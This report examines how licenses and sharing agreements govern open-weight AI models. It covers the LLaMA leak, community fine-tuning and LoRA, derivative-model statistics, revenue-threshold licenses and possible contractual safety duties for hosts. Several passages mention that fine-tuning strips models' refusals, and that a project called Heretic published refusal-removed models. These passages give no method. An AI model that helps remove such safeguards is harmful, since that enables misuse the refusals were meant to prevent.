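# License Terms and Sharing Agreements for Frontier AI Models as a Means of Governance

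## Open weights, licenses and what a license can ask for

Some companies that train advanced AI models keep them on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the trained model as a file anyone can download, with a license that sets out who may use it and on what terms. Some licenses require little more than keeping a copyright notice, while others forbid particular uses, require large companies to negotiate a separate agreement, or require anyone who adapts the model to impose the same rules on the next user. A developer cannot shut off a model it has published, so the license is often its main remaining way to influence how people use it. For that reason, some developers have tried to use licenses as a form of governance.

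Licenses for downloadable models matter more now that these models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones. In August 2026, downloadable models held eight of the top ten places by volume on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

### Weights, copies and fine-tuning

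A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs a vast number of examples through the model and adjusts the weights until it produces the intended outputs. Afterwards, the weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). An external hard drive can hold them, but running the model at a useful speed takes far more hardware than a home computer has.

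Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large panel of experts. Fine-tuning avoids most of that cost by taking the finished weights and training them further on a smaller set of new examples, which changes how the model behaves. A fine-tuned model may write better in a minority language or take medical notes in a clinic's preferred format. NTIA, the telecommunications and information agency of the US Commerce Department, found in 2024 that such customization needs much less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and expected the gap to widen. People can also merge several models into one, or shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, and neither requires new data. A model made from another model's weights in any of these ways is called a derivative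 model.

Fine-tuning can remove behavior as well as add it. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A user who has the weights can remove these refusals by fine-tuning and then post the altered model for others.

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model, because they sit on users' own disks with no connection to the developer. Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can get the file from someone who saved it. In 2023 the French company Mistral released a model over BitTorrent, a system in which users share pieces of a file with one another, so no single source could be shut down. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that no one can ensure that every existing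 copy receives safety updates.

NTIA adds, however, that users of the largest models are more likely to run them in commercial data centers, which gives legal demands such as takedown requests an identifiable target.

### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Companies and journalists often call such models open source, but that term has a narrower meaning. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. Under that definition, everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose and without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a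 substantially equivalent system.

Many open-weight models are released without the data information the definition requires. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that included it. The omission limits what outsiders can learn. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted new information into the training data of Olmo, an open-source model from the institute Ai2, and watched how the model memorized or forgot it. They could not have done this with the weights alone.

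A model can also fail to qualify as open source because of its license terms, even when every component is public. Under the Initiative's older standard for software, explained clause by clause in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), a license may not discriminate against any person or group, or restrict use in any field of endeavor. The Initiative originally wanted businesses to join the community and feared licenses that would shut them out.

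When Meta described its Llama 2 model as open source in 2023, the Open Source Initiative gave a further reason against restricting fields of use in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*: nobody can know beforehand what good or harm a technology will do in a given field. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets, and its developers had not needed to foresee any of these uses. Meta's terms for Llama prohibit its use in operating critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company, which may not use Llama to help manage a city's power grid. The ban covers uses that would be reckless along with others that might prevent blackouts. The Initiative objects even to a term requiring users to follow the law, because laws conflict between countries and some are unjust.

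This reasoning is strongest for broad fields such as medicine or energy. It is weaker against a ban on something nobody would defend, such as exploiting children, where the open-source position amounts to leaving the matter to criminal law. Either way, a developer cannot both forbid uses and release the model as open source. Open-source licenses can still set some conditions. For example, the Open Source Initiative allows a license to require that modified versions be released under the same terms as the original, an arrangement called copyleft.

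### Permission and promise

Strictly, a license is permission from someone who holds a right. Eben Moglen, a lawyer who enforced software licenses for the Free Software Foundation, compared it to a dinner invitation. The guest isn't trespassing, because the owner has allowed them in, and they have promised nothing in return. A contract is an exchange of obligations, such as a promise for a promise or a promise for a payment. This distinction may be less firm than the example implies, because TechnoLlama's *a licence or a contract*, a blog post that quotes Moglen, suggests that he alone came up with it.

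The distinction is still useful here, because permissions and promises fail under different circumstances. Permission matters only if the person giving it holds a right over the thing, usually copyright. Where such a right exists, someone who copies the work outside the permission infringes that right, whether or not they agreed to anything. A contract can exist without copyright, but it binds only the people who entered into it. If a company accepts a developer's terms, downloads a model and passes the file to a stranger, the stranger has made no promise to the developer.

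Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) combines the two. It grants permission under Meta's intellectual property rights, and it also treats anyone who clicks "I Accept", or who uses or distributes the model, as having agreed to its terms. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that developers probably own no rights in their weights, so it is doubtful how much of this a court would enforce.

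### From private use to permissive release

A license is only one way to control a model, and developers who want more control can release less of the model. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged releases from 2018 to 2022 on a scale from fully closed to fully open. More open releases let outsiders examine the system better but make the risks harder for the developer to control. Six positions on such a scale are worth distinguishing when discussing licensing.

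At the closed end, only the developer's own staff use the model. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were examples in 2022. The developer has full control unless the model is stolen or leaked.

The next option is paid access through the company's servers. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, while the company keeps the weights. It can log what each customer does, cap the number of requests, correct the model for everyone at once, and close accounts. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model this way. The company's control is incomplete, because users find wordings that get around a model's safeguards, and NTIA cites research in which fine-tuning removed protections from GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI had never published.

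Under structured access, the developer lets selected people, typically outside researchers, study the model through a controlled channel, sometimes in more depth than a paying customer could. The developer keeps the weights file and can track what the researchers do and end their access. Solaiman notes that people with this kind of access are also unlikely to come away with a modified version of the model.

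A developer that shares weights under a signed agreement knows who received them and can pursue a signatory who breaks the terms. But because the recipient has a copy, the developer can no longer monitor the model's use or switch it off. Solaiman calls such agreements unreliable as a technical mechanism, because the developer cannot fully monitor whether recipients pass the weights on, but grants that they still create a barrier. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, opened a hosted version, and the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had offered to approved researchers, leaked in 2023.

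Developers who offer weights for download with conditions attached do not vet the people who download them. Anyone can get the file, perhaps after clicking to accept the terms, and the developer may not know who has a copy. Meta states that once people have downloaded a Llama model, it cannot see what they put into it or get out of it. Meta can still bring legal claims against users whose breaches it learns about, and it can write different terms for its next model.

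Permissive release also gives up most of that claim. Under a license such as MIT or Apache 2.0, people may do almost anything with the model if they keep the notices. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) releases the weights of a Swiss model, trained only on public data, under Apache 2.0. But before downloading them, each person must agree to an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses, and that assent is recorded. Apache 2.0 contains no such list, so the policy presumably binds users through the recorded assent, which someone who gets the weights from a friend never gives.

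### Four kinds of condition

A developer can use license conditions to govern who may use the model, for what purposes, and at what scale, as well as what users owe to anyone who receives the model or its derivatives from them.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* restricts who may use Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text. Meta grants no license for them to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. People who only use a finished product that contains a model are exempt. One odd result, which Meta explains to users, is that a person living in the EU may use a model at work for a non-European employer but not for a project of their own.

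BigScience (2022), the international research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, wrote a license for other developers to adopt. The license mainly restricts the purposes for which a model may be used. An attachment lists thirteen restrictions, one of which forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation."

The Kimi K3 license sets a condition for companies that run models on their own servers and sell access to them. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using the model commercially.

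The BigScience license also requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the same use restrictions, as an enforceable provision, in their own agreement with the next user. Offering the model as an online service counts as distribution. The ban on medical advice is therefore meant to bind every later user.

A developer could notice some breaches far more easily than others. The location of a company's headquarters is public and its revenue often is, but a clinic that runs a downloaded model on a patient's blood test leaves no trace that the developer could find. Compliance can be just as hard to interpret, because a power company that never planned to run its grid on Llama keeps to Meta's terms without doing anything differently. Terms on weights and access work as governance only if they lead somebody to build, sell or release something different, or to hold back.

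## How released weights led to community fine-tuning

Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023 under strict license terms, and the weights leaked about a week later. Because the license did not change, the case helps separate the effects of license terms from what happens regardless of them once people have the weights.

### The LLaMA release and leak

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, as a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The company published the code but gave the weights only to people it approved. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) says Meta chose a noncommercial license focused on research to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse." Meta would decide case by case on applications from academics, people in government and civil society organizations, and industry research laboratories.

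Meta trained its LLaMA models on more text than was usual for their size, to get strong performance from small models, which cost less to run. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-weight model could run on a single graphics processor and beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks. A leaked copy of GPT-3 would have been useless to most people because they lacked the hardware to run it, but many more people could run LLaMA.

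The approval process kept access to the models restricted for a week. On March 3, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the complete set. Someone then used Meta's GitHub page to propose that the company add the link there, CyberScoop reported. A Meta spokesperson conceded that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Meta also said it would continue its open research practices, according to Fortune (2023).

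Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA*. On March 20, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project page that helped people download the weights (Meta, 2023). Meta alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made of the page infringed its rights to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 pages in the network. Under US copyright law, a website that promptly removes material after such a notice avoids liability for having hosted it. Meta could therefore get the pages removed without proving its doubtful claim to a copyright in the weights, but it had nobody to send a notice to about the torrent.

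In June, members of a U.S. Senate (2023) subcommittee wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the model's "unrestrained availability." They worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and asked how Meta had assessed the risks before releasing it. One early misuse may not have resulted from the leak. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the 13-billion-parameter version into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, and users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, which would mean that Meta had reviewed and approved his access.

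Other users worked on getting the models to run on ordinary machines. Manson's *LLaMA Timeline* reproduces a chronology of this work from a leaked Google memo. One programmer got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, though too slowly to be practical. Another, Georgi Gerganov, made it fast enough to use on a MacBook's main processor by storing each weight in 4 bits, about a quarter of the usual space.

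### Alpaca and Vicuna

The original LLaMA continued whatever text it received, so someone who typed a question might get back a list of similar questions. Turning such a model into an assistant takes many examples of instructions with good answers, which are expensive if people write them. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues had an OpenAI model write the examples for *Alpaca*, a Stanford University project that appeared ten days after the leak.

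The team started with 175 human-written instructions and answers. They used some of these to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write more in the same style, producing 52,000 examples for less than $500 in fees. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the examples for three hours, using eight Nvidia A100 data-center chips. Renting the chips for that long would cost less than $100.

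Five students who had built Alpaca compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. This is weak evidence that the two were equally good, because the judges had built one of the models and the test consisted of user requests in areas such as email, social media and office software, which don't demand much knowledge. Alpaca also invented facts more often than text-davinci-003 and gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The team acknowledged that its evaluation was limited in scale and diversity. Other developers took notice of the cost, which is better established than the comparison result. A university group had spent less than $600 to make a raw model behave much like a commercial assistant.

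Alpaca's developers barred commercial use of the model for three reasons. They had fine-tuned it from LLaMA's weights, which carried a noncommercial license, and they considered themselves bound to carry that term over. They had also used an OpenAI model to generate the 52,000 training examples, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models to develop competing ones. Finally, they had not designed adequate safety measures for general use.

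Alpaca's developers published the examples and the training recipe and opened a public demo, which they later closed, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. They withheld the weights while they asked Meta for guidance, so Meta's terms did affect what they released. But the terms did little to stop others from making the same model, since anyone with LLaMA and the published examples could repeat the training. The developer Eric Wang soon published software that did so within hours on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Alpaca's developers hadn't needed the leaked LLaMA weights, because academics could apply to Meta for them, but most people who used Wang's software at home probably did. *Runaway LLaMA* called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright.

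Vicuna, from a group spanning several universities, followed within weeks and cost about $300 to train. Its developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted publicly on ShareGPT. According to the Google memo, this let them avoid the restrictions on OpenAI's paid service because they never had to request the text from OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to judge the results, a method the memo calls suspect, though the memo also rates Vicuna materially better than earlier models. Two other projects, GPT4All and Koala, each cost about $100 to train.

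### Low-rank adaptation

The Stanford team had adjusted all 7 billion weights, which is why they needed data-center chips. Wang used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method Microsoft researchers had published in 2021. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. In the 7-billion LLaMA, many of these have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million numbers each. Full fine-tuning can change every one of them independently. LoRA relies on the assumption that a useful change is simpler than that and can be built up from a few patterns. It writes the new matrix as

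W′ = W + BA

where W is the original matrix and stays fixed. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 table, so the change can reach every entry of W. But B and A together contain only 4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, and these are all that the computer has to train, 1/256 of the original total.

The 8 is the rank, which the person doing the training chooses. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but makes a larger file. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts A and B until the outputs resemble the examples. The method saves a lot of memory because a computer must store several working values during training for each number it adjusts, and this method adjusts far fewer numbers.

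The result is a small file called an adapter. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 32 layers, so adapting two matrices of this size in each layer means training about 4.2 million numbers. Those numbers take up roughly 8 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the model, so many email services would accept the adapter as an attachment.

Adapters made Meta's license harder to apply. Posting Alpaca's full weights would have meant distributing an altered copy of LLaMA, but an adapter contains only the weights its developer trained, and each user combines it with a copy of LLaMA from Meta or the torrent. The Google memo concluded that adapters were therefore "independent of the original license from Meta."

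This probably goes too far as a legal conclusion. A researcher who had accepted Meta's terms was still bound by them when training an adapter, and a license can define derivatives broadly enough to include one. In practice, though, Meta had lost some control. Its notice to GitHub had concerned material in which it claimed copyright, and that claim would have been harder to make about an adapter that contained none of Meta's weights. Users combined the adapter with those weights on their own computers, where Meta could not observe them.

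To comply with Meta's license, Vicuna's developers published the differences between their weights and LLaMA's, so only someone who already had LLaMA could reconstruct the model. They had no way to check whether that person had got LLaMA from Meta.

### Why Meta allowed commercial use

By the spring of 2023, anyone who could use BitTorrent could get LLaMA's weights, so the noncommercial license mostly kept the model from companies that followed the law. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use, with an acceptable use policy and a requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users get a separate license.

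The leak may have made this decision easier, but Meta's public reasons had more to do with its business. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2023 that Meta, unlike some of its competitors, did not sell cloud computing and so had less reason to keep such software to itself. If the industry standardized on Meta's tools, Meta could use other companies' improvements, and its costs might fall. A noncommercial license hindered this plan because the companies best placed to improve LLaMA could not lawfully put it in a product. When Meta announced Llama 2, it also argued that wider access would help people find and fix flaws, and said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first version.

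Developers were also gaining alternatives to LLaMA. In March 2023 the chip company Cerebras released models it had trained from scratch on GPT-3's design. In April the volunteer project Open Assistant published a set of training examples and showed that fine-tuning on them worked for Pythia, an openly available model, as well as for LLaMA. A company could avoid Meta's terms by accepting a somewhat weaker model.

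### Derivative models in 2026

Community fine-tuning has grown from a few dozen projects in 2023 into a routine way of making models. Hugging Face's latest survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), was published on November 30, and the Chinese news site ifeng summarized the figures in *Hugging Face报告* (凤凰网, 2026). Hugging Face now has more than 3 million public models, and more than 170,000 derive from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

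Other counts of Qwen derivatives vary considerably, partly because people count different things. In March, Hugging Face (2026) put the number at more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. In August, Alibaba put it at more than 300,000 in a statement reported by Fortune (2026), about twice Hugging Face's count of 151,448 that month. Constellation Research quotes the August survey as finding that developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Four more months at that rate would bring the total to roughly 175,000, which fits the November figure.

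Google's models came second in August, with 82,506 derivatives. Qwen had 4.7 times as many as Llama, which puts Llama at about 32,000. These totals favor older models, so the share of new derivatives better reflects what developers now choose. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked derivatives of about 1,500 leading open language models, excluding derivatives with five or fewer downloads and files that only repackage a model for home computers. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026, while Qwen's rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%.

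Many derivatives involve little new training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranged the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face into family trees. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants. Of the 18 made directly from it, 13 were compressed versions and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the fine-tuned models had descendants of their own.

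Most models on the site also have very few users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article about the August survey, reports that 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Some uploads also don't reflect a person's decision to build something. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the site's new repositories, which include datasets and apps as well as models.

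Companies also adapt other developers' models. According to the same article, most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that US organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models. Some were trained further, while others were compressed, converted to another format or adjusted for a particular chip.

### Effects of the license and of availability

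Developers can use a license most effectively against people they can identify. In a case reported in May 2026, Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a free software project that removes models' refusals. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, Heretic took its Llama derivatives down from every repository it controlled. The notice changed who was publishing the altered models and probably made them a little harder to find.

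This kind of pressure may be getting harder to apply because more publishers are individuals. Hugging Face's March survey found that models from independent developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from about 70% to 37%. Many of these individuals compress or adapt a large company's model and publish the result. That company can write to any of them through the site, but reaching them all would take thousands of messages.

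A license also determines who can sell a product without risking a lawsuit, and that changed significantly from LLaMA to Llama 2. Lambert and Brand attribute the wide adoption of Llama 3, the next version, partly to its license, which they call permissive although it kept conditions like Llama 2's. They also credit the range of sizes Meta offered, and their figures don't separate the two causes.

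It is less clear that restrictive terms reduce how much people build on a model. In Laufer and colleagues' data, FLUX.1-dev, an image generator whose standard license is noncommercial, had the most direct derivatives of any model. Google required anyone who redistributed its Gemma models to include its terms, which prohibited uses such as sexual chatbots. Even so, Gemma and Llama each continued to account for about 10% of new derivatives through early 2026, more than any other family except Qwen. Some of those derivatives carried looser licenses than the originals, so the counts do not show that people followed the terms.

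Permissive licensing could explain Qwen's rise, since Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, but so could Qwen's many sizes and frequent updates. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its main models under terms at least as loose, and they perform very well, but most are far too large for an individual to fine-tune. DeepSeek has a smaller share of new derivatives than Llama or Gemma. This suggests that being able to afford to adapt a model matters more than its license terms, at least for the hobbyists and small teams who make most derivatives.

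Companies with products to sell have more reason to care about license terms, and competition for these companies may be pushing developers toward looser terms. In the fall of 2026, Meta released Muse-Glimmer-30B under an Apache license, without the user threshold or the list of forbidden uses that it had attached to Llama. The model had 1.25 million downloads by the time of Hugging Face's November survey.

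## Dual licensing: free use for most, a separate agreement for large companies

While Meta was dropping its user threshold in the fall of 2026, other developers were adding conditions for businesses that make money from their models. Moonshot AI had added such a condition to Kimi K3's license in July, and Mistral added one to its Large 4 license in October. Both licenses let most people use the model for free but require certain companies to negotiate a separate agreement first. This is a form of dual licensing, or offering the same work under two sets of terms. Software companies used dual licensing more than twenty years before anyone tried it with model weights.

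### How it worked in software

The Swedish company MySQL AB gave away its database under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft license. A business could run and modify the database internally without owing anything. But if it distributed a program with the database built in, the GPL could require it to release the whole program's source code under the same license. A company selling accounting software, for example, could pay MySQL AB for a second license without the copyleft condition if it did not want to publish its code. Sun Microsystems bought MySQL AB in 2008 for about $1 billion.

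A company that uses dual licensing can sell an exception only for code whose copyright it controls. If two hundred volunteers had each written part of the database and kept their rights, MySQL AB would have needed permission from all of them. Companies that use dual licensing therefore usually ask outside contributors to sign over their copyright or grant the company very broad rights.

Dual licensing also depends on customers wanting to escape the free license, and cloud computing weakened that motive. A cloud company that runs a database on its own servers and rents out access never distributes the program, so the GPL's main condition doesn't apply. A later license, the AGPL, closes this gap by requiring companies that let people use modified software over a network to offer those users the source code. Some database companies went further and adopted terms aimed at cloud companies, so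 their software no longer counted as open source. Redis did so in 2024 and returned to open source with the AGPL in May 2025. Willison, who had expected to make little use of a new Redis feature because of its license, welcomed the change. He noted that Elasticsearch had also chosen the AGPL when it returned to open source.

### Why model developers use thresholds

A model developer can usually meet the single-owner condition, since one company trains the model and holds whatever rights exist in the weights. Copyleft is less useful to it. A copyleft condition on weights could force a company to publish a fine-tuned version that it distributed, but most companies that profit from a model either run it for their own staff or sell access to it, and neither involves distributing the weights. A product that sends text to a model is also a separate program, so the condition probably wouldn't reach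 its code. Few companies would therefore pay for a separate license to avoid the condition. Copyleft appears only occasionally in model licenses, according to the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*.

The simplest alternative is to charge for all commercial use. Mistral did this with several earlier models, including Mistral Large and Pixtral Large. Mistral AI's *Model weights* lists them under a research license and offers companies a paid commercial one. The Chinese company MiniMax took a similar approach with its M2.7 model in 2026. According to BestHub's summary of the license, businesses of any size need written authorization before using the model commercially and must display "Built with MiniMax M2.7."

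The drawback is that small companies may never try the model, and a young developer needs them to. According to the newsletter Interconnected, Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed and attracted so little interest that it published the weights of later ones. Those models made the company known abroad, but other companies earned money by hosting them. Moonshot could not take that business back because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, and it had to pause new sign-ups after K3's debut. A threshold lets a developer in this position keep the free users who spread its model while asking larger hosts for a share of their revenue.

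### The commercial clauses compared

Meta's license for Llama 4 sets a size limit that applies only as of the model's release date. If the products of a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release, the company has no rights under the license unless Meta grants them, and Meta may refuse at its sole discretion. A startup that passes 700 million users a year later is unaffected. Very few companies exceeded the limit, and those that did, such as Google, mostly competed with Meta. The clause therefore works more as a way to block rivals than as a way to charge large companies. Meta did earn money from Llama in another way, by receiving a share of the revenue that some hosts made from the model, according to a court filing that became public in March 2025.

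Mistral set a far lower threshold for Devstral 2, a coding model it released in December 2025. A company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month is "not authorized to exercise any rights under this license." This rules out internal use and experiments as well as sales. The restriction also covers derivatives, including those made by third parties, so a large company cannot avoid it by downloading someone else's fine-tuned copy. Only the preceding month's revenue counts, so under a literal reading, a retailer that takes in $25 million in December and $15 million in January would lose its rights in January and regain them in February. The clause also mentions the revenue of a user's employer, which could exclude a programmer at a large company who wants to try the model at home. Mistral released the smaller Devstral Small 2 under Apache 2.0, which has no such conditions.

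Kimi K2's license requires large companies to publicize the model rather than pay for it. Moonshot AI (2025) added one paragraph to the MIT license. Any commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 in its interface. Moonshot used the same paragraph for K2.5 in January 2026, changing only the name.

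K3's license still requires very large products to name the model, and it adds a separate agreement for companies that offer hosting, which it calls "Model as a Service." The $20 million annual revenue threshold for this agreement covers a corporate group's total revenue, not only its revenue from K3. Interconnected calls the figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The requirement may also extend beyond hosting, since a hosting company above the threshold needs the agreement before using K3 "for any commercial purpose." Read literally, that includes a cloud company that uses K3 only to help its own programmers.

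Mistral's license for Large 4 has no revenue threshold. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains that anyone who runs a Model as a Service business, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate license for any commercial use. The license defines such a business as one that gives outsiders access to the model through a hosted service and lets them meaningfully control its inputs, settings or training data. The definition excludes products that build the model into particular features, and services that only pass requests on to a model someone else runs. Less than a year earlier, Mistral was charging large companies in any industry. It now charges hosts regardless of their size, so a bank that could not use Devstral 2 under its license can run Large 4 for free.

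Amazon released its coding model Ergo on December 1, 2026, under its own license, the Amazon Ergo open-weight license. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes the license as more generous than its name suggests, but not open source, and distinguishes unconditionally permitted uses from those permitted under conditions.

### Four companies under three licenses

Suppose four organizations want to use these models, and none has affiliates with other revenue. A hospital runs the model on its own servers to summarize patient records. Two hosting companies sell access to the model, one earning $12 million a year and the other $30 million. The fourth organization sells a coding assistant that earns $25 million a month.

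Under K3's terms, the hospital can use the model for free because it sells no access to it. The smaller host only has to keep the license notices. If a larger group with $10 million in other revenue bought that host, their combined revenue would be $22 million and the host would need an agreement. The $30 million host needs one before it starts hosting the model. The license doesn't set a price, so the two companies have to negotiate it.

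The coding company earns ten times as much as the larger host but probably needs no agreement, as long as it offers K3 as part of an assistant and doesn't also sell direct access to the model. It would have to display the model's name if the K3 license keeps the $20 million monthly revenue threshold from the K2 and K2.5 licenses.

Devstral 2's terms give very different results, partly because its $20 million revenue limit is monthly, or about $240 million a year. Both hosts fall well below that. The coding company exceeds it and has no rights without a separate license. The hospital's position depends on its total revenue, even though it earns nothing from the model. Many large hospitals take in more than $20 million a month and would have to pay or choose another model.

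| | Kimi K3 | Devstral 2 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, internal use | Free | Free only if it took in $20 million or less last month | Free |
| Host, $12 million a year | Free | Free | Needs an agreement |
| Host, $30 million a year | Needs an agreement | Free | Needs an agreement |
| Coding product, $25 million a month | Displays the model's name, at K2's threshold | No rights without a separate license | Free, unless customers get open access to the model |

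The coding company's position under Large 4 is the hardest to settle because customers of a coding assistant can type whatever they like, and the license doesn't specify how much freedom counts as "meaningful control over the inputs." KIberblick advises companies building such products to ask Mistral first.

### Cursor and the duty to display a name

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tested Moonshot's naming clause in March 2026. It announced a model called Composer 2 and described some of the training it had done itself, but didn't name the model it had started from. A user soon found an internal identifier that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

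Cursor's Lee Robinson then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open base, but said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model. Robinson also said that Cursor was following the license. Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI as part of an authorized commercial partnership. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, said that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was "a miss" and promised to mention the base in the announcement of the next model.

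Under the public license alone, Cursor should have displayed "Kimi K2.5" in its editor. Press reports put Cursor's revenue at about $2 billion a year, or roughly $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. The clause covers derivatives regardless of how much work went into them, so Robinson's figure for Cursor's own share of the computing doesn't affect the requirement.

The partnership probably changed Cursor's obligations under the license. A developer can waive a condition that exists for its own benefit, and Moonshot did not suggest in its statement that Cursor had broken the license. The companies did not publish the contract, so it is unclear whether it removed the naming requirement, replaced it with a payment, or left it in place unenforced. The case therefore shows little about whether Moonshot could have forced an unwilling company to comply. Customers learned what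 Composer 2 was built on from a stray identifier and the publicity that followed.

It also shows a weakness in using private agreements for governance. Moonshot wanted the credit, but displaying the name would also have helped customers, some of whom care whether their tools rely on a Chinese model, and they had no say in the negotiations. A developer could likewise agree in private to waive a safety duty in a public license, and the people it protected might never find out.

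### What a second agreement could require

A separate agreement can set conditions that would be unworkable in a public license, because the developer can keep in contact with the companies that sign it. The most useful condition might be a duty to report incidents. A company that hosts Kimi K3 can monitor traffic that Moonshot never sees, and a contract could require the host to tell Moonshot within a few days if a customer used the model to break into a corporate network. Moonshot could then warn other hosts and train its next model to refuse similar requests. Some customers would object to having their data shared, but a report could describe the method of attack without identifying anyone.

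A contract could also require hosts to install safety updates promptly. When Mistral released Large 4, it warned that the model might make it easier to attack other people's computer systems, and it planned to strengthen the safeguards over the following months. Every commercial host of Large 4 needs an agreement with Mistral, so Mistral could make this a condition of the license.

Testing matters most when a company fine-tunes a model before selling access to it, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. The agreement could require the company to run the same misuse tests before and after fine-tuning and to withhold the new version if it helps with dangerous requests much more often than the original.

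Security duties would achieve less, because there is little point in requiring a host to guard a file that anyone can download from Hugging Face. They make sense for unpublished weights, such as those a host receives early to prepare for a model's launch, and for a host's own fine-tuned version if it is more dangerous than the original.

Some licenses already limit further training, although developers have mostly used these limits to hold back competitors. Llama 2's license prohibited using the model's outputs to improve other language models, and Meta removed that ban with Llama 3.1. Databricks, which hosts Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their outputs to build or improve anything that competes with Kimi. It may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach. People who download Kimi K2.5 face no such ban, because its license is the MIT license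 with the naming clause added. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, benefits most from Databricks's rule and presumably asked for it. If so, a developer has already used its relationship with a host to impose conditions on customers that are not in its public license. It could pass on safety duties in the same way.

At least one large commercial agreement has included terms closer to safety. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop artificial general intelligence before OpenAI declared that it had done so, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power. Microsoft's rights to later models would come with "appropriate safety guardrails," which the announcement didn't define. The limits were far above the computing power used for the leading models of the time, so they constrained little at first. The deal also covered closed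 models, and Microsoft was a close partner that had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

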